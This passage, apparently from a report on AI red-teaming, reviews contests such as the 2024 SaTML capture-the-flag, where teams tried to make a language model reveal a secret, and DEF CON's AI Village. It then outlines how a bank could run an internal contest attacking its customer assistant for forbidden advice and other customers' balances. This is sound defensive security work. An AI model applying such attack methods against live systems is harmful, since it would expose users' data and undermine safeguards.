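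Research conferences attract more people from machine learning. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, held a contest in 2024 in which teams built defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret, then attacked each other's. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) provides all 44 accepted defences and 137,063 chats, which companies can use for practice. CAMLIS, a smaller annual conference, is for people who apply machine learning to security problems. The security vendor Protect AI started MLSecOps, an online community with a podcast. In 2024, AI Village announced an AI Cyber League, in which student teams attack and defend models (Goldman, 2024, *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance*).

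### Who comes, what they win and who benefits

People who give up a weekend to attack a model are already interested in security. The organisers can point to exceptions, such as the community college students they raised money to bring to the 2023 event and the top earner in 2024, who had never heard of model evaluations. But none of the three has published a count of attendees by profession, and McGregor and colleagues suspect that they were able to judge every report partly because the hackers had such similar experience. Most of the machine-learning specialists were there as judges. An engineer who has never thought about attacks is unlikely to attend unless an employer sends them.

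Organisers are among those who complain that contests reward clever prompts. DEF CON Franklin titled its chapter on the 2024 event "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit" and argued that many impressive hacks had not made systems secure. In the same chapter, Cattell responds by proposing to keep the crowd of participants but ask for statistical evidence and feed the results into a permanent disclosure programme. NIST adds that contests show how defences hold up against people who keep adapting, which a fixed test can't do. Both replies are reasonable, and the 2024 rules did produce better reports than single prompts. The rules helped less with weaknesses in the surrounding software, because the players had little of it to attack.

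Sponsors get publicity from these events. In 2023 companies received credit for taking part, while the hidden names meant that none could be shown to have come last. Employees of Cohere and Google, whose models were under test, helped write the results report, and all the partners saw it before publication. The report describes its analysis as independent. The organisers could also argue that they needed the companies' agreement because players would otherwise have been breaking the terms of service. Google later ran a contest for the DEF CON community that offered its own security assistant, and reported that 77% of respondents found the assistant very or extremely helpful. That is market research and doesn't show what anyone learned about attacks. Events like these can still be useful to attend, but nearly all the accounts of their success come from people who ran or paid for them.

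### Whom to send where

| Person | Event | What to bring back |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst new to machine learning | AI Village at DEF CON | One attack to try on a company model, with an engineer |
| Security tester who will assess models | A contest that requires flaw reports, like the 2024 event | A report that a developer accepted, or the reasons for rejecting it |
| Engineer new to security | An online contest like the one on Kaggle | A worked attack on a type of model the company uses |
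| An engineer and a tester together | A contest with both attack and defence, like SaTML's | A defence that survived, and what broke the others |

Sending one person from the security team and one machine-learning engineer to an event is probably better than sending two people from the same team, because they will still know each other afterwards. No one has tested this.

### A small internal contest

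An afternoon contest reaches people who would never go to a security conference in Las Vegas. The hypothetical bank could run one for ten engineers and ten security staff, using a test copy of its customer assistant with invented accounts.

1. **Write claims that players can disprove.** The engineers might claim that the assistant refuses at least 95% of requests for investment advice, and that no customer can see another's balance. One success is enough to disprove the second claim, but the first needs a rate.

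2. **Show how the system fits together.** Each pair, one engineer and one member of the security staff, gets a diagram that includes the filters and the account database. This gives them something to attack besides the prompt.

3. **Provide two sample reports.** One should be good and the other should be a rejected one with the reasons. Farley asked for an example after the 2024 event, and the judges also found that players didn't know what they wanted.

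4. **Rehearse on the real network.** Someone signs up and plays from the room itself a few days earlier. The platform should record every prompt and answer, so that nobody can submit only the failures.

5. **Bring enough judges.** At a trial at Howard University in 2023, the organisers needed about one for every five players, so the bank needs four, from both groups. They sit in the room and answer questions. Someone from compliance decides what counts as investment advice.

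6. **Pay more for patterns than for single tricks.** The first pair to find a trick gets a small prize. For the large one, they write 40 new requests that use it, before seeing any answers. If the assistant really refuses 95% of such requests, it would answer six or more of the 40 only about 1% of the time, so six is a reasonable threshold.

7. **Limit easy tasks to one message.** Cattell recommends this because it makes players try many ideas instead of wearing the model down. Harder tasks should allow long conversations, which were more successful in the SaTML contest.

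8. **Give every accepted report an owner before people leave.** A month later, the organiser checks how many weaknesses the owners have fixed and asks each pair whether they have spoken since. If the reports are all still open, the bank should spend the next free afternoon fixing them instead of holding another contest.
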